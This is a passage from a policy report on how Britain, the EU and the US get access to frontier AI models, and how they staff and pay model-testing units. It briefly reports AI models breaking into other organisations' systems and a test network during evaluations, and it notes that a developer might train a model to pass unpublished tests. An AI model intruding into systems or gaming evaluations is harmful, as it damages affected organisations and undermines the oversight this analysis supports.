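AISI depends on a similar agreement. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) starts from the fact that the institute has no legal power to make a developer share a model, and that only legislation could give it one. Huawei cooperated partly because British approval could help it win customers elsewhere. AI developers also benefit from expert testing and a reputation for openness, but the leading ones do not need Britain's approval to sell their models worldwide.

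In 2026 it became clear that access depended on the US government as well as the companies. In June OpenAI limited the release of a new model at the government's request, and the government approved a limited release of Anthropic's strongest cyber model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them.

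The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared their models with partners. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model, saying it was available only to a set of American organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI.

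The American reasoning had some merit. A model that can find unknown flaws in software gives an advantage to whoever has it first, so defenders should get it before attackers do. But AISI works for a close ally and wanted to test the models. While the request was in place, British officials had to accept the developers' account of any new model or rely on American testers.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its position that month. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) described the change as a sign of a softer stance on international safety work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. Anthropic had withheld a model before the first report, so AISI probably went without some access for longer.

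AISI was testing a pre-release OpenAI model again by November. It had only four days with that model, so a seventeen-day interruption at the wrong time could cover the whole testing period for a major release.

A British law requiring access would help if a company were reluctant, but less so if the company's own government had told it to refuse. Britain could keep an untested model off its market, but a developer already reserving the model for American customers would lose little.

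### The EU's power to demand access

The EU AI Office has had the legal powers that AISI lacks since 2 August 2026. They cover general-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties for the developers of the most advanced ones. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that the office can use in turn:

- It can demand documents and information, such as technical records and reports on a model.
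- If these are not enough, or if its panel of scientists raises an alert about a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer has to provide access, including to source code if asked.
- It can require the developer to comply with the rules or reduce a risk, and in the most serious cases to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion. Article 101 of the AI Act sets the same 3% limit for companies that withhold information or refuse access, although Christoph gives the maximum as 1%. With a 1% limit, a developer with something serious to hide might have found it cheaper to refuse an inspection than to fail one.

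The office began cautiously. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reported in August that the office preferred to start with "technical compliance dialogues", in which it discusses its concerns with a developer before using formal powers. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a complaints tool, a secure channel for whistleblowers and a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which had just held its first meeting. It announced no formal investigation.

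The office may still use its stronger powers. The Commission opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, within months of gaining the power. That case was against X, and it took two years to reach a fine. An office with few specialists also has good reason to ask for documents before it tries to evaluate a model. But a developer can release several models in two years, so a fine for a bad safety claim might arrive when hardly anyone still uses the model it concerned.

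The EU's powers also have gaps. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A model that a company keeps for its own staff, or for a few American organisations, may never reach the EU market and so may escape inspection. The AI Office might have had no more success than AISI in getting access to Mythos 5.1.

Source code also reveals less about an AI model than it did about Huawei's equipment. An engineer can work out what a telecoms program will do by reading its code. The code that runs a language model is comparatively short, and the model's behaviour depends mostly on billions of numerical weights that nobody can read in the same way. The office would learn more by running the model with its safeguards off, and the Act's wording allows it to ask for other technical means of access.

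### Reports to American states

California and New York have given state agencies the right to receive certain reports but little power to inspect a model. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and a report on each new frontier model. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

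Large developers must also give the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. Few other governments receive regular information on models that the public cannot yet use. However, the definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers events that cause death or injury, so the cases in which Claude broke into other organisations' systems during tests might not have qualified.

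The Office of Emergency Services mainly coordinates the response to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. It also houses the state's cyber security centre, so it has people who can understand a report of a hacked network. It is less clear that anyone there could tell whether a developer's assessment of internal risk was sound. SB 53 does not empower the office to test the model or demand the evidence behind a summary. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outside experts cannot read them on the office's behalf. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, but would first have to know that a report was false or missing.

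New York's RAISE Act is due to apply from January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and the reports will go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services. The department supervises banks and insurers and has enforced its own cyber security rules since 2017, so its examiners are used to checking whether a company follows its stated procedures. That experience would help them check developers' claims about safeguards and security. The office will need to hire people with different skills to judge whether a model has a dangerous ability.

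### What each level of access allows

Testers' access to a product limits how strong their findings can be. The levels of access below cannot be ranked in a single order, because a tester with more access of one kind may still be unable to answer a question that requires another kind.

| Access | What a tester can conclude | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Whether a determined user can get dangerous help from the product on sale | What the model could do without its safeguards |
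| Unrestricted model | What the model is able to do when nothing holds it back | Whether the safeguards on the public version work |
| Internal records | Whether the company followed its procedures, and how the model has behaved in real use | Anything the company did not record or did not hand over |
| Staff interviews | Why the company made its decisions, and which records to ask for next | Whether staff remember accurately and speak freely |

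Testing the public product is the nearest equivalent to the FCC's road tests, because it needs no special arrangement with the developer. A tester can prove that a safeguard fails, but if the model refuses a dangerous request, the tester cannot tell whether it has the ability to help. A government also needs to know this, because someone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards.

AISI answered that question for GPT-6.2 Astra by running it on the Zero Energy network with its cyber safeguards off. The same access would not have shown whether users could get the public version to carry out a similar attack. An inspector would have needed internal records to find the gap in Anthropic's biological weapons filters.

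Records are most useful when the inspector chooses which ones to see. Huawei's presentation in Shanghai described a sound process, and officials found the problem only when they picked the example themselves. An AI reviewer could ask for every incident in a randomly chosen week, or for logs showing when a safeguard of the reviewer's choice was running. A developer that selects the evidence can be honest and still leave out important information, as METR's reviewers found when they compared public reports with the material Anthropic had withheld.

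Interviews can help reviewers find records they did not know existed. A safety researcher may mention that the team stopped a test early, and the reviewer can then ask for the results. An interview is weak evidence on its own, particularly if a manager is present or the person fears for their job. The EU's confidential whistleblower channel may produce franker accounts, but it depends on someone coming forward.

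With any of these kinds of access, the tester also has to know that the model under test is the one the public will use. The Huawei centre failed to solve this problem, but it is easier to solve for a model's weights. A developer can compute a short digital fingerprint of the weights, which changes if anyone alters even one number, and give it to the government at the time of the test. An inspector with access to the company's servers could compute it again after release. The fingerprint would not reveal changes to the filters, hidden instructions or tools around the model, so the inspector would have to check those separately and repeatedly while the model was on sale.

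## Borrowing specialists through secondment

A government can have access to a model but no staff able to test it. Secondment is often the quickest remedy, because specialists already have current skills and only need their employer to release them temporarily. But secondees have to satisfy both the government and the employer they will return to.

### How a loan works

The US Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow people from universities, state and local governments and certain non-profits. GAO's *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022) draws on 53 loan agreements and interviews with officials at four agencies that use the Act.

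The agency and the home organisation first agree on the work, how long it will last and how to divide the cost. The home organisation keeps paying the person's salary and benefits, and the agency can reimburse all, some or none of this. The four agencies usually reimbursed most or all of it. A secondment can last up to two years, and the parties can extend it to four.

The agency then checks the person's qualifications, background and finances, much as it would for a permanent recruit. A supervisor at the agency directs the work. The agreement usually limits what the person may do with data and research results, and the federal law against disclosing companies' trade secrets also applies. Work on secret material needs a security clearance, which can take up much of a short secondment. If clearance took six months, as it typically did at the Huawei centre, someone on a nine-month secondment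 would have full access for only three.

People on loan may have to declare their financial interests, depending on their duties. It is a crime for them to take a substantial part in a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of their employer. After they leave, they may not try to influence the government on another party's behalf in a specific case they worked on. Officials at the Department of Energy told GAO that some candidates had turned down loans because of restrictions like this one.

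Federal employees can also go on loan to outside bodies, and must then work for the government for at least as long as they were away. Specialists coming in have no such duty and normally return to their employers as soon as the loan ends, so the agency keeps only what they wrote down or taught to colleagues.

### Schemes in Brussels, London and Washington

The four agencies GAO studied rarely used the Act. People on loan made up less than 1% of each agency's civilian staff, and officials said many managers did not know the scheme existed.

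The European Commission more routinely uses seconded national experts, most of whom are officials from member states. Their employers keep paying their salaries, and the Commission adds an allowance. They normally stay for no more than four years in total, and they assist permanent officials but do not take formal decisions. The scheme brings in people who know how national administrations work. It is less useful for finding people who have trained a frontier model, because hardly any of them work for a national administration.

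Britain's Expert Exchange placed mid-career academics and engineers in DSIT policy teams for up to nine months. The government worked with the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to find them. Its successor, the part-time DSIT Fellowship, offered 25 places in its 2025/26 cohort, each for two or three days a week over 12 months. That is equivalent to 10 to 15 full-time posts, spread over subjects that include quantum technology and space policy.

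DSIT credits earlier fellows with shaping major government strategies, but it has an interest in praising its own scheme. Part-time work may suit a strategy that takes a year to write, but it suits model testing less well. AISI had four days with the pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and a part-time fellow would have missed at least one of them.

The US Tech Force is much larger. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's personnel agency, launched it in December 2025 to recruit about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms. According to Defense One's *After shedding thousands of feds, Trump admin's new 'Tech Force'* (2025), the government had by then pushed out hundreds of thousands of employees and dismantled many of its technology units. Some of the recruits were therefore filling gaps the government had recently created.

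About 500 engineers had joined Tech Force by mid-November 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). That is half the original goal but high by past standards. LawAI's *US Tech Force* notes that the previous administration's AI hiring drive brought in around 250 people in a year, and that the US Digital Corps had 70 fellows in its 2024 cohort.

Most Tech Force members are new, early-career staff whom the government employs directly, but the scheme also borrows some managers from its partner companies. There were 37 of these companies by June, according to MeriTalk. Agencies use the recruits for all kinds of technology work, so their number is weak evidence of whether the US government can check safety claims. *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* (Newhouse, 2026) describes a House bill that would make it easier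 for such fellows to stay, which would help agencies keep people they have already trained.

### What auditors found at the National Science Foundation

The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds about a quarter of federally supported basic research at American universities. It relies on borrowed staff, whom it calls rotators, far more than most agencies do. Rotators review research proposals and help decide which ones to fund, so they may be judging technical work by people they know. Auditors have studied them for more than a decade.

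The rotators were expensive. Lerner (2015), the foundation's inspector general, told Congress in *Is NSF Properly Managing its Rotating Staff?* that 184 rotators cost an extra $6.7 million a year, or more than $36,000 each. NSF matched their university salaries and usually paid their living expenses in Washington. GAO's *National Science Foundation* (2018) reports that 63 of the 162 rotators in 2017 earned more than the top salary for senior federal executives. Thirty-six of these higher earners worked in the computing and engineering directorates, so a government borrowing AI specialists should expect to pay at the high end.

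These figures compare rotators with the average permanent employee in a similar post. NSF argued that it could not have hired people of the same quality at federal salaries. If so, the comparison overstates the cost. Officials at the four agencies in GAO's later study said that a loan was often cheaper than a permanent hire when they needed someone only briefly. A loan is harder to justify on cost when an agency fills the same post with a series of borrowed staff, as NSF commonly did.

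NSF also let its staff spend up to 50 of their 250 working days a year on their own research. This left them less time for the foundation's work, but it kept their knowledge current, which matters even more in AI.

One rotator's case shows how rules on conflicts of interest can fail. She arrived in March 2012 from an institution that wanted NSF funding, and nobody made a clear plan to keep her away from its applications. She reviewed several proposals that contained letters of support from that institution, including one she had written herself. She did not complete the required ethics course until the last day of the year.

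An ethics official then asked for someone from outside the division to re-examine the awards. Her supervisor assured senior managers that there was no sign of bias before he had received the reviewer's assessment. The reviewer saw little justification for the award. A second reviewer was not told about the conflicts.

Soon after she left, her institution applied for $14 million to fund a project she would lead. NSF's computer system should have warned staff not to discuss the application with her for a year, but she was using a new identity number that did not carry the warning. Lerner could not find out who had created the number, though it seemed to have been someone inside NSF.

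A single case cannot show how common such failures are, but GAO's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970* found in 1989 that agencies did not always make people on loan disclose their finances. NSF already had a disclosure form, an ethics course and a cooling-off period in 2012. The managers who had to enforce these rules also needed the rotator to keep working, and they let her work for months without complying. Managers at an AI body with few specialists would face similar pressure.

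The evidence on lost knowledge is thinner, although Lerner described "almost constant turnover" among NSF's senior staff. One employee told GAO that a borrowed executive had no experienced deputy, and that the executive's unfamiliarity with NSF caused inefficiencies throughout the first year. NSF often paired rotators with permanent staff to prevent this. In November 2017, rotators led six of its seven directorates, and all seven had a permanent deputy head.

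GAO based this part of its work on a handful of interviews. NSF had never fully evaluated what its rotators contributed, partly because they worked so closely with permanent staff that the two groups' contributions were hard to separate. The claims that rotators bring fresh ideas and that they waste time learning the job therefore both rest mostly on the opinions of people who worked with them.

Rotators also held many senior posts. According to the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Review of NSF's Use of Non-Federal Employees in Supervisory Positions* (2025), they made up almost 10% of supervisors in October 2024 but half of division directors. OPM had made clear in 2022 that people on loan could lead projects but could not rate, discipline or reward federal employees. The American Institute of Physics reports that NSF later planned to move rotators out of key leadership posts and cut their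 number from nearly 400 to about 70. An agency that fills its senior technical posts with borrowed staff can lose much of its leadership when the limits on their supervisory role are enforced.

### Secondees from AI developers

A specialist who helped train a frontier model a few months ago may know more about testing it than anyone in government. That person will have seen which evaluations the model passed easily, how the safeguards work and which results the company argued about. Academics seldom have this knowledge, because few universities can afford to train such models. But the specialist's employer has a stake in almost everything an AI testing body decides.

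The Intergovernmental Personnel Act avoids the problem by excluding ordinary companies, but Tech Force accepts employees from them. OPM says partner companies, which include OpenAI and xAI, can nominate employees for temporary government service. The borrowed managers take unpaid leave. FedScoop reports that they may keep restricted stock units (promises of company shares at a later date) that they have earned but not yet received. In January 2026, Nextgov's *Trump's Tech Force hiring effort extends application deadline* noted that it was still unclear how these managers would avoid conflicts of interest.

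Few specialists would join a government for two years if they had to give up their unvested shares, which at a successful AI company can be worth several years' salary. But if a seconded manager is owed $2 million in shares, a government finding that cut the company's value by 5% would cost the manager $100,000. Selling the shares would remove that financial interest, but not the hope of returning to a good job at the company.

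The usual safeguard is recusal, which means staying out of any case that involves a conflict of interest. Recusing secondees from judging their employer's models is fairly simple, but it is less clear whether they may judge a rival's. A harsh finding could delay the rival's release and help the employer, and lawyers could argue about whether this effect is direct and predictable enough for the secondee's involvement to break American law. If an agency takes the cautious view, a secondee from one leading developer cannot judge any leading developer's models.

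Rival developers also have to trust the arrangement. A developer that shares its models voluntarily, as developers do with AISI, might refuse if a competitor's employee could see the results. In the United States it would be a crime for the secondee to reveal trade secrets, but specialists cannot forget a useful idea when they return to their employer. The government has a similar worry about its own secrets, because a secondee who learns how its unpublished tests work could later help the employer train a model that passes them.

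Cooling-off periods deal with only part of this. NSF's rule lets former rotators return to their universities and apply for money, but for a year they must use a substitute in any discussions with NSF about their proposals. An AI testing body could likewise bar a returning secondee from representing the developer in dealings with it. This would stop the person from using friendships there to soften a finding, but not from quietly advising colleagues at the company. A ban on returning to the developer would be more effective, but it would end the secondment scheme, because no employer would lend staff on those terms.

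Governments can avoid most of these problems by assigning developers' employees to work that is not about any one company. These employees could, for example, explain to permanent staff how a training run works or help write a testing method that the government intends to publish. Former employees who have sold their shares are better suited to judging particular models, though they may still have friends at the company and may have to avoid judging models they worked on.

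### Fellows paid by outside funders

A government can also take on specialists whose salaries come from a foundation. In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

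Critics argued that this gave a wealthy funder influence over AI policy. They thought the fellows would shift attention from present harms, such as discrimination, to the risk of an AI catastrophe. They also pointed to Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, companies that might gain if strict licensing kept out smaller competitors. Horizon replied that its funders did not choose the fellows or their placements, that the fellows worked for their host offices, and that it gave them no policy agenda.

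The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress through such a fellowship since 1973. Without these fellows, a congressional office with a small budget may have to get its technical advice from lobbyists, who have a more direct interest in the outcome.

Horizon's reply addresses the charge that funders give fellows instructions, but it is a weaker answer to the worry about selection, since a programme can attract and choose people who already share its funder's concerns. Hosts can reduce this risk by publishing who pays each fellow and by taking fellows from several programmes. For a body that tests models, the simplest solution is for the government to pay the salaries itself. The sums are small, and outside funding would give a developer that dislikes a finding a reason to call it biased.

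### Experts placed inside developers

People can also go on loan in the other direction, to the labs. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risk, "potentially embedded within the AI labs", according to a transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). That day's official announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), mentions the independent experts but not the embedding, which suggests that the government was still considering the idea.

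METR's team of six inside Anthropic is an example. Embedded experts can read internal records and ask nearby staff about them, but they may still be unable to tell the public what they learn. Liam Byrne, the MP who published the transcript, pointed out to Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's evidence.

Like resident inspectors at nuclear plants, embedded experts may come to see things the company's way. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had teams of examiners working inside the largest banks. In 2009 it asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review its supervision. One employee told him they had seen capture set in within three weeks on the job. This was one person's impression, but Beim also found that supervisors were too deferential to the banks and reluctant to speak up.

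Embedded AI experts would need a much shorter limit than the seven years that American nuclear inspectors may spend at one plant, perhaps a year, because they would work closely with a small group of people in a fast-moving company. They could not go straight to another developer, because they would take the first one's secrets with them, but they could return to a government testing team for a time in between.

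The experts' independence would also depend on who employs them and who can block their reports. The government should pay them, and they should not be free to take a job with the developer soon after the secondment ends. Colleagues who have never worked at the developer should review their conclusions, since outsiders are more likely to question assumptions that insiders no longer notice. The experts also need a confidential way to tell officials anything the developer will not let them publish.

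Such a scheme could take up a large part of a small institute's staff. Placing two people at each of five developers would require ten specialists, almost half of the 21 in the earlier illustration. The agencies that GAO studied seldom lent out their own employees because they could not spare them. According to TechInformed, British officials considered making the Expert Exchange two-way, so that civil servants might spend time in universities or industry. Rules like the American one on service after a loan would help the government benefit from what those civil servants learned.

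### How far a unit can rely on short stays

Secondment works best for tasks that have a clear end and produce something the government keeps, such as a new test or a trained colleague. It is also useful when a government needs an unusual skill for a few months. It works badly for tasks that depend on remembering what a developer did or promised earlier.

| Task | Academic or official on loan | Developer's employee on loan |
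|---|---|---|
| Teaching permanent staff how models are trained | Useful, but may lack recent experience | Very useful |
| Designing a test | Suitable | Suitable only if the government will publish the test |
| Judging a particular company's model | Suitable after checks on funding and shares | Unsuitable for the employer's models, and usually for its rivals' |
| Following a developer's promises from model to model | Stay usually too short | Unsuitable |
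| Managing the team | Needs a permanent manager | Needs a permanent manager |

A unit can absorb some turnover as long as enough experienced people remain to teach the newcomers. Suppose a specialist needs six months to learn the work and arrivals are evenly spread. If everyone stays for four years, an eighth of the staff are still learning at any time. That share rises to a quarter with two-year stays and two-thirds with nine-month stays. In the last case, each experienced person has two learners to train and will leave within three months.

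A unit of two-year secondees could run tests competently, but it would lose knowledge as quickly as a unit staffed by rotating officials. Good records would help, though they seldom include the reasons colleagues distrusted a particular result. In a team of five covering one risk area, at least two people should be long-term employees, so that if one resigns, the other can still teach the secondees.

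## Building a technical unit inside government

A government that wants its own specialists as well as secondees usually has to recruit from the same small group of people that developers want to hire.

Britain, the European Union and the United States have all tried to build technical AI units inside government since 2023. Britain's AISI got generous funding and exemptions from the normal hiring rules, but no law defines its job. The EU AI Office has a law to enforce but has struggled to fill its posts. CAISSI, the American unit, has had little money and no law of its own, and in early November 2026 it still had no permanent director.

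### How a taskforce became AISI

AISI began in 2023 as a taskforce under Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, with £100 million in funding and the technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair. It became an institute that November, at Sunak's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Its founders wanted to keep it free of much of Whitehall's usual procedure. Hogarth later compared it to "great startups within government", according to Transformer's autumn 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

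In less than three months, AISI had hired people with a combined 50 years of technical experience at frontier developers, according to *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, from the Brussels think tank CFG. That could be as few as ten people with five years each. But even a few respected researchers make the next hires easier, because researchers care a great deal about who they will work with.

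By mid-2026, AISI's leaders came from AI developers, universities and the intelligence services. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, had left Google DeepMind to join. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had led the governance team at OpenAI, and Adam Beaumont, the interim director, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had about 250 staff in August 2025. About 90 were technical, and the others worked on policy, strategy and operations, including recruitment and dealing with the rest of government. A year later it had more than 100 technical staff. AISI gives its budget as £66 million a year, and it has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the government promised it an additional £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

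AISI has no law to enforce, which probably helps it recruit. Its researchers can spend their time studying and testing models, while an enforcement office also has to write guidance, answer complaints and prepare cases that will survive in court. Few machine learning researchers want to do that work, but someone has to do it for a finding to bind a developer.

### Hiring without an open competition

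In 2024 AISI asked the Civil Service Commission, which oversees recruitment on merit, for help because open competition was too slow. Developers often take about a week to get a top AI researcher from application to first day, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). A civil service competition commonly takes months.

The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 allows the Commission to exempt an appointment from fair and open competition if the needs of the service justify it. DSIT argued that the institute's work was urgent and required skills the rest of government lacked.

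The Commission normally considers such exceptions individually. For AISI it tried "class approvals", which let the institute hire a small number of people without seeking approval for each one. AISI must keep to agreed limits on the types of role it fills and follow an agreed selection process, which includes technical and behavioural interviews. It also reports to the Commission on how it uses the approvals. The Commission was satisfied enough to raise DSIT's allowance of exceptions and to offer the same arrangement to other organisations.

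This account comes from the regulator that approved the scheme, and it does not say how many people were hired or how quickly they started. AISI does seem to assess candidates thoroughly. Its adverts describe up to six stages, including a technical assessment, a research interview and a final meeting with senior leaders. A weak candidate with good connections would struggle to pass them all.

The more likely danger is that a small field hires from within itself. Many AI safety researchers know each other and share assumptions about which risks matter, and technical interviews would not reveal a shared blind spot. Publishing appointments helps outsiders notice a pattern, but the Commission publishes individual exceptions only at Pay Band 2 (director) and above, and most researchers are well below that grade.

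Exceptions also last for a fixed period. Someone hired this way would normally have to win an open competition to become permanent, so a rule that speeds up recruitment can make it harder to keep staff two or three years later. A government that wants to keep these people should plan the competition well before their contracts end, because AI developers can make them offers sooner.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) can also hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, according to its careers page. Non-technical staff must meet the normal civil service nationality rules. However, the common levels of security vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. A researcher who moves from California may therefore start work quickly but remain unable to see secret material relevant to the tests.

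### What AISI can pay

British departments can pay digital specialists under a special framework, but AISI's research jobs fall outside it. The institute instead offers a base salary tied to civil service grades, plus a technical allowance that staff receive as ordinary pay.

The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *Misuse Red Team* advert, which closed on 30 September 2026, was for researchers who attack the safeguards on frontier models. It listed five pay levels. In its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advert that June, AISI expected to fill a similar post at Level 4. A red team researcher at the top of that level would get a base salary of £47,355 and an allowance of £47,645, or £95,000 in total. AISI would also pay 28.97% of the base salary, or £13,719, into their pension.

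Without the allowance, the same person would earn about half as much, which is roughly what a generalist at that grade would get. Anthropic pays much more. In spring 2026 it advertised a London post at £260,000 to £370,000 (*Research Engineer/Scientist, Alignment Science*). Another of its adverts, reposted by Built In as *Research Engineer, Science of Scaling*, went up to £630,000. Anthropic also gives full-time employees equity.

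| Position | Yearly pay | Employer's addition |
|---|---|---|
| Level 4 base salary alone | £47,355 | £13,719 pension contribution |
| AISI researcher, top of Level 4 | £95,000 | £13,719 pension contribution |
| AISI researcher, Level 7 | £145,000 | £21,613 pension contribution |
| Anthropic alignment researcher, London | £260,000–£370,000 | Equity and benefits |

The top AISI salary is therefore 56% of the lowest salary in Anthropic's alignment advert. The jobs may differ in seniority, but not by enough to explain the gap.

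AISI raised the Level 4 base salary by £3,160 between the June and September job adverts and cut the allowance by the same amount. Total pay stayed at £85,000 to £95,000, and new recruits gained only about £915 a year in pension contributions. If AISI treats existing staff the same way, a civil service pay rise will not increase their take-home pay until they move up a level.

The institute could afford to pay more. If it had 100 technical staff each earning £105,000, the bottom of Level 5, their salaries and pension contributions would cost about £12.3 million a year, less than a fifth of the £66 million budget. Doubling every salary would add £10.5 million and still leave each person £50,000 below Anthropic's minimum. Fairness to other officials is the harder problem, because a researcher may already earn twice as much as a policy adviser on the same grade.

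For some people, the work makes up for part of the difference. AISI's researchers get models from several competing developers before release and can compare the written reasoning those models produce. Someone at a single developer would rarely see a rival's model in such detail. AISI also lets its staff publish. These attractions depend on access to models, which AISI partly lost for a time in autumn 2026. During a long interruption, AISI could lose staff as well as test results.

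### A strong law and empty posts in Brussels

The EU AI Office, which opened in 2024, has powers that AISI lacks, including the power to demand access to a model, but has found it harder to hire people who could use that access.

Published counts of the AI Office's staff can be confusing because they cover different groups. The whole office had more than 125 people in autumn 2025 and planned to add 35 by the end of the year. According to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told the European Parliament in 2026 that the office had more than 140 people, so it had apparently missed its target.

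Most of these people do not assess frontier models. Virkkunen said the safety unit had over 40 people, mostly with technical backgrounds, particularly in cyber security. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the unit had 36 staff in late July. Some staff may have left, or the two figures may have been counted differently. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports 71 staff across the safety unit and the unit that handles regulation and compliance.

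In November 2025 the Commission wanted 53 more staff to centralise enforcement and run a scheme for supervised trials of AI systems, according to *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The following July, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the Commission was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. They could not all have started work by 2 August, when the enforcement powers began. The Commission was accepting applications for contract posts in the AI Office until 8 September (European Commission, 2026), and Politis reports that about 40 positions would become available during 2027.

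Filling 38 posts would bring the two units to 109 people. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had argued that they needed at least 200. Eight think tanks have asked for the enforcement team to grow from 36 to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech news item. Both requests come from people who want stronger enforcement, so they may overstate the need. But the earlier illustration of 21 specialists covered only testing and building tools for one government. The AI Office also has to examine developers' documents, follow up incidents and defend its decisions in court, and the two units would be stretched if several developers needed attention at once.

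Pay explains some of the difficulty. In 2025 the office advertised salaries of about $55,000 to $120,000, and András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that rigid pay scales made it hard to attract people from companies. But the better-paid jobs in Brussels were not obviously worse paid than the equivalent ones in London, since $120,000 was about £89,000, within AISI's Level 4 range, and EU staff pay little tax.

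The hiring process seems to have done more damage. It took several months, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, said some candidates took other jobs while they waited. Commission staff also have to be EU citizens, which excludes most of the British and American specialists AISI can hire, and many officials want a balance between the 27 nationalities. These practices make sense in an institution that has to keep the trust of every member state, but they leave a very small pool of candidates. Siddhi Pal, who researches AI policy at the think tank Interface, said many of the Europeans with the right skills had already moved to the United States or to cities with more AI companies.

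The post of lead scientific adviser took the longest to fill. Applications closed in December 2024, and the Commission announced around the end of July 2026, about 19 months later, that it had appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford. The safety unit also lacked a permanent head in autumn 2025, more than a year after the office opened. A vacancy at the top makes other jobs harder to fill, because candidates do not know who will direct their research.

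The AI Office did attract some strong specialists. Jan Brauner, who had worked at Oxford and the research organisation RAND, was the first member of its safety unit, and colleagues joined from Google and AISI. In 2025, at least two people left the office for AISI.

The new contracts may make it harder to recruit and keep staff. They run for one year at first, and the Commission can extend them to a maximum of six. Six years would be a long stay in a young field, but someone with a mortgage may hesitate to move to Brussels for a one-year contract. The office must also let contract staff go after six years, when they know the developers best.

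By autumn the shortage was affecting the office's work. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation which found that limits on staff and money had hampered enforcement of the AI Act. Voss said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

### CAISSI and the White House

The United States has most of the world's leading developers but spends much less than Britain on testing their models. CAISSI, whose full name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets $10 million a year. That is about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. If each specialist cost $300,000 in pay and overheads, CAISSI's budget would cover 33 people and leave almost nothing for computing.

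The US AI Safety Institute opened under President Biden and soon appointed Paul Christiano, a respected alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, as its head of AI safety. The Trump administration later changed the institute's name and priorities.

The centre got a new director in April 2026, but the government fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, resigned after three months. A Commerce Department official said everyone had understood Fall's appointment to be temporary (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, who leads the centre's parent agency, took over as acting director while the department looked for a replacement. Officials expected to name one within weeks, but had not done so by early November.

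The centre also stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems performed. In August, members of Congress began asking why. Without published findings, outside researchers cannot correct the centre's methods, and the centre cannot build the kind of public reputation that gave the FDA much of its influence.

Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that CAISSI's staff have recently been reporting informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others think that closeness to the president could give the centre a higher profile and perhaps more money.

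The second view is worth taking seriously because AISI has benefited from a similar connection. In its job adverts, AISI promises recruits "direct lines to No. 10", and until September 2026 Leung was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. A prime minister's interest can help a unit get the Treasury to fund an unusual salary or a developer to return a call.

But AISI kept publishing while it had that connection, so readers could see that GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into the institute's hardest test network, whatever ministers thought of the news. If CAISSI could publish again, a connection to the White House might well strengthen it. While its findings stay private, outsiders can't tell whether the White House is using them or changing them. Informal reporting makes this worse, because there may be no record of who asked for what.

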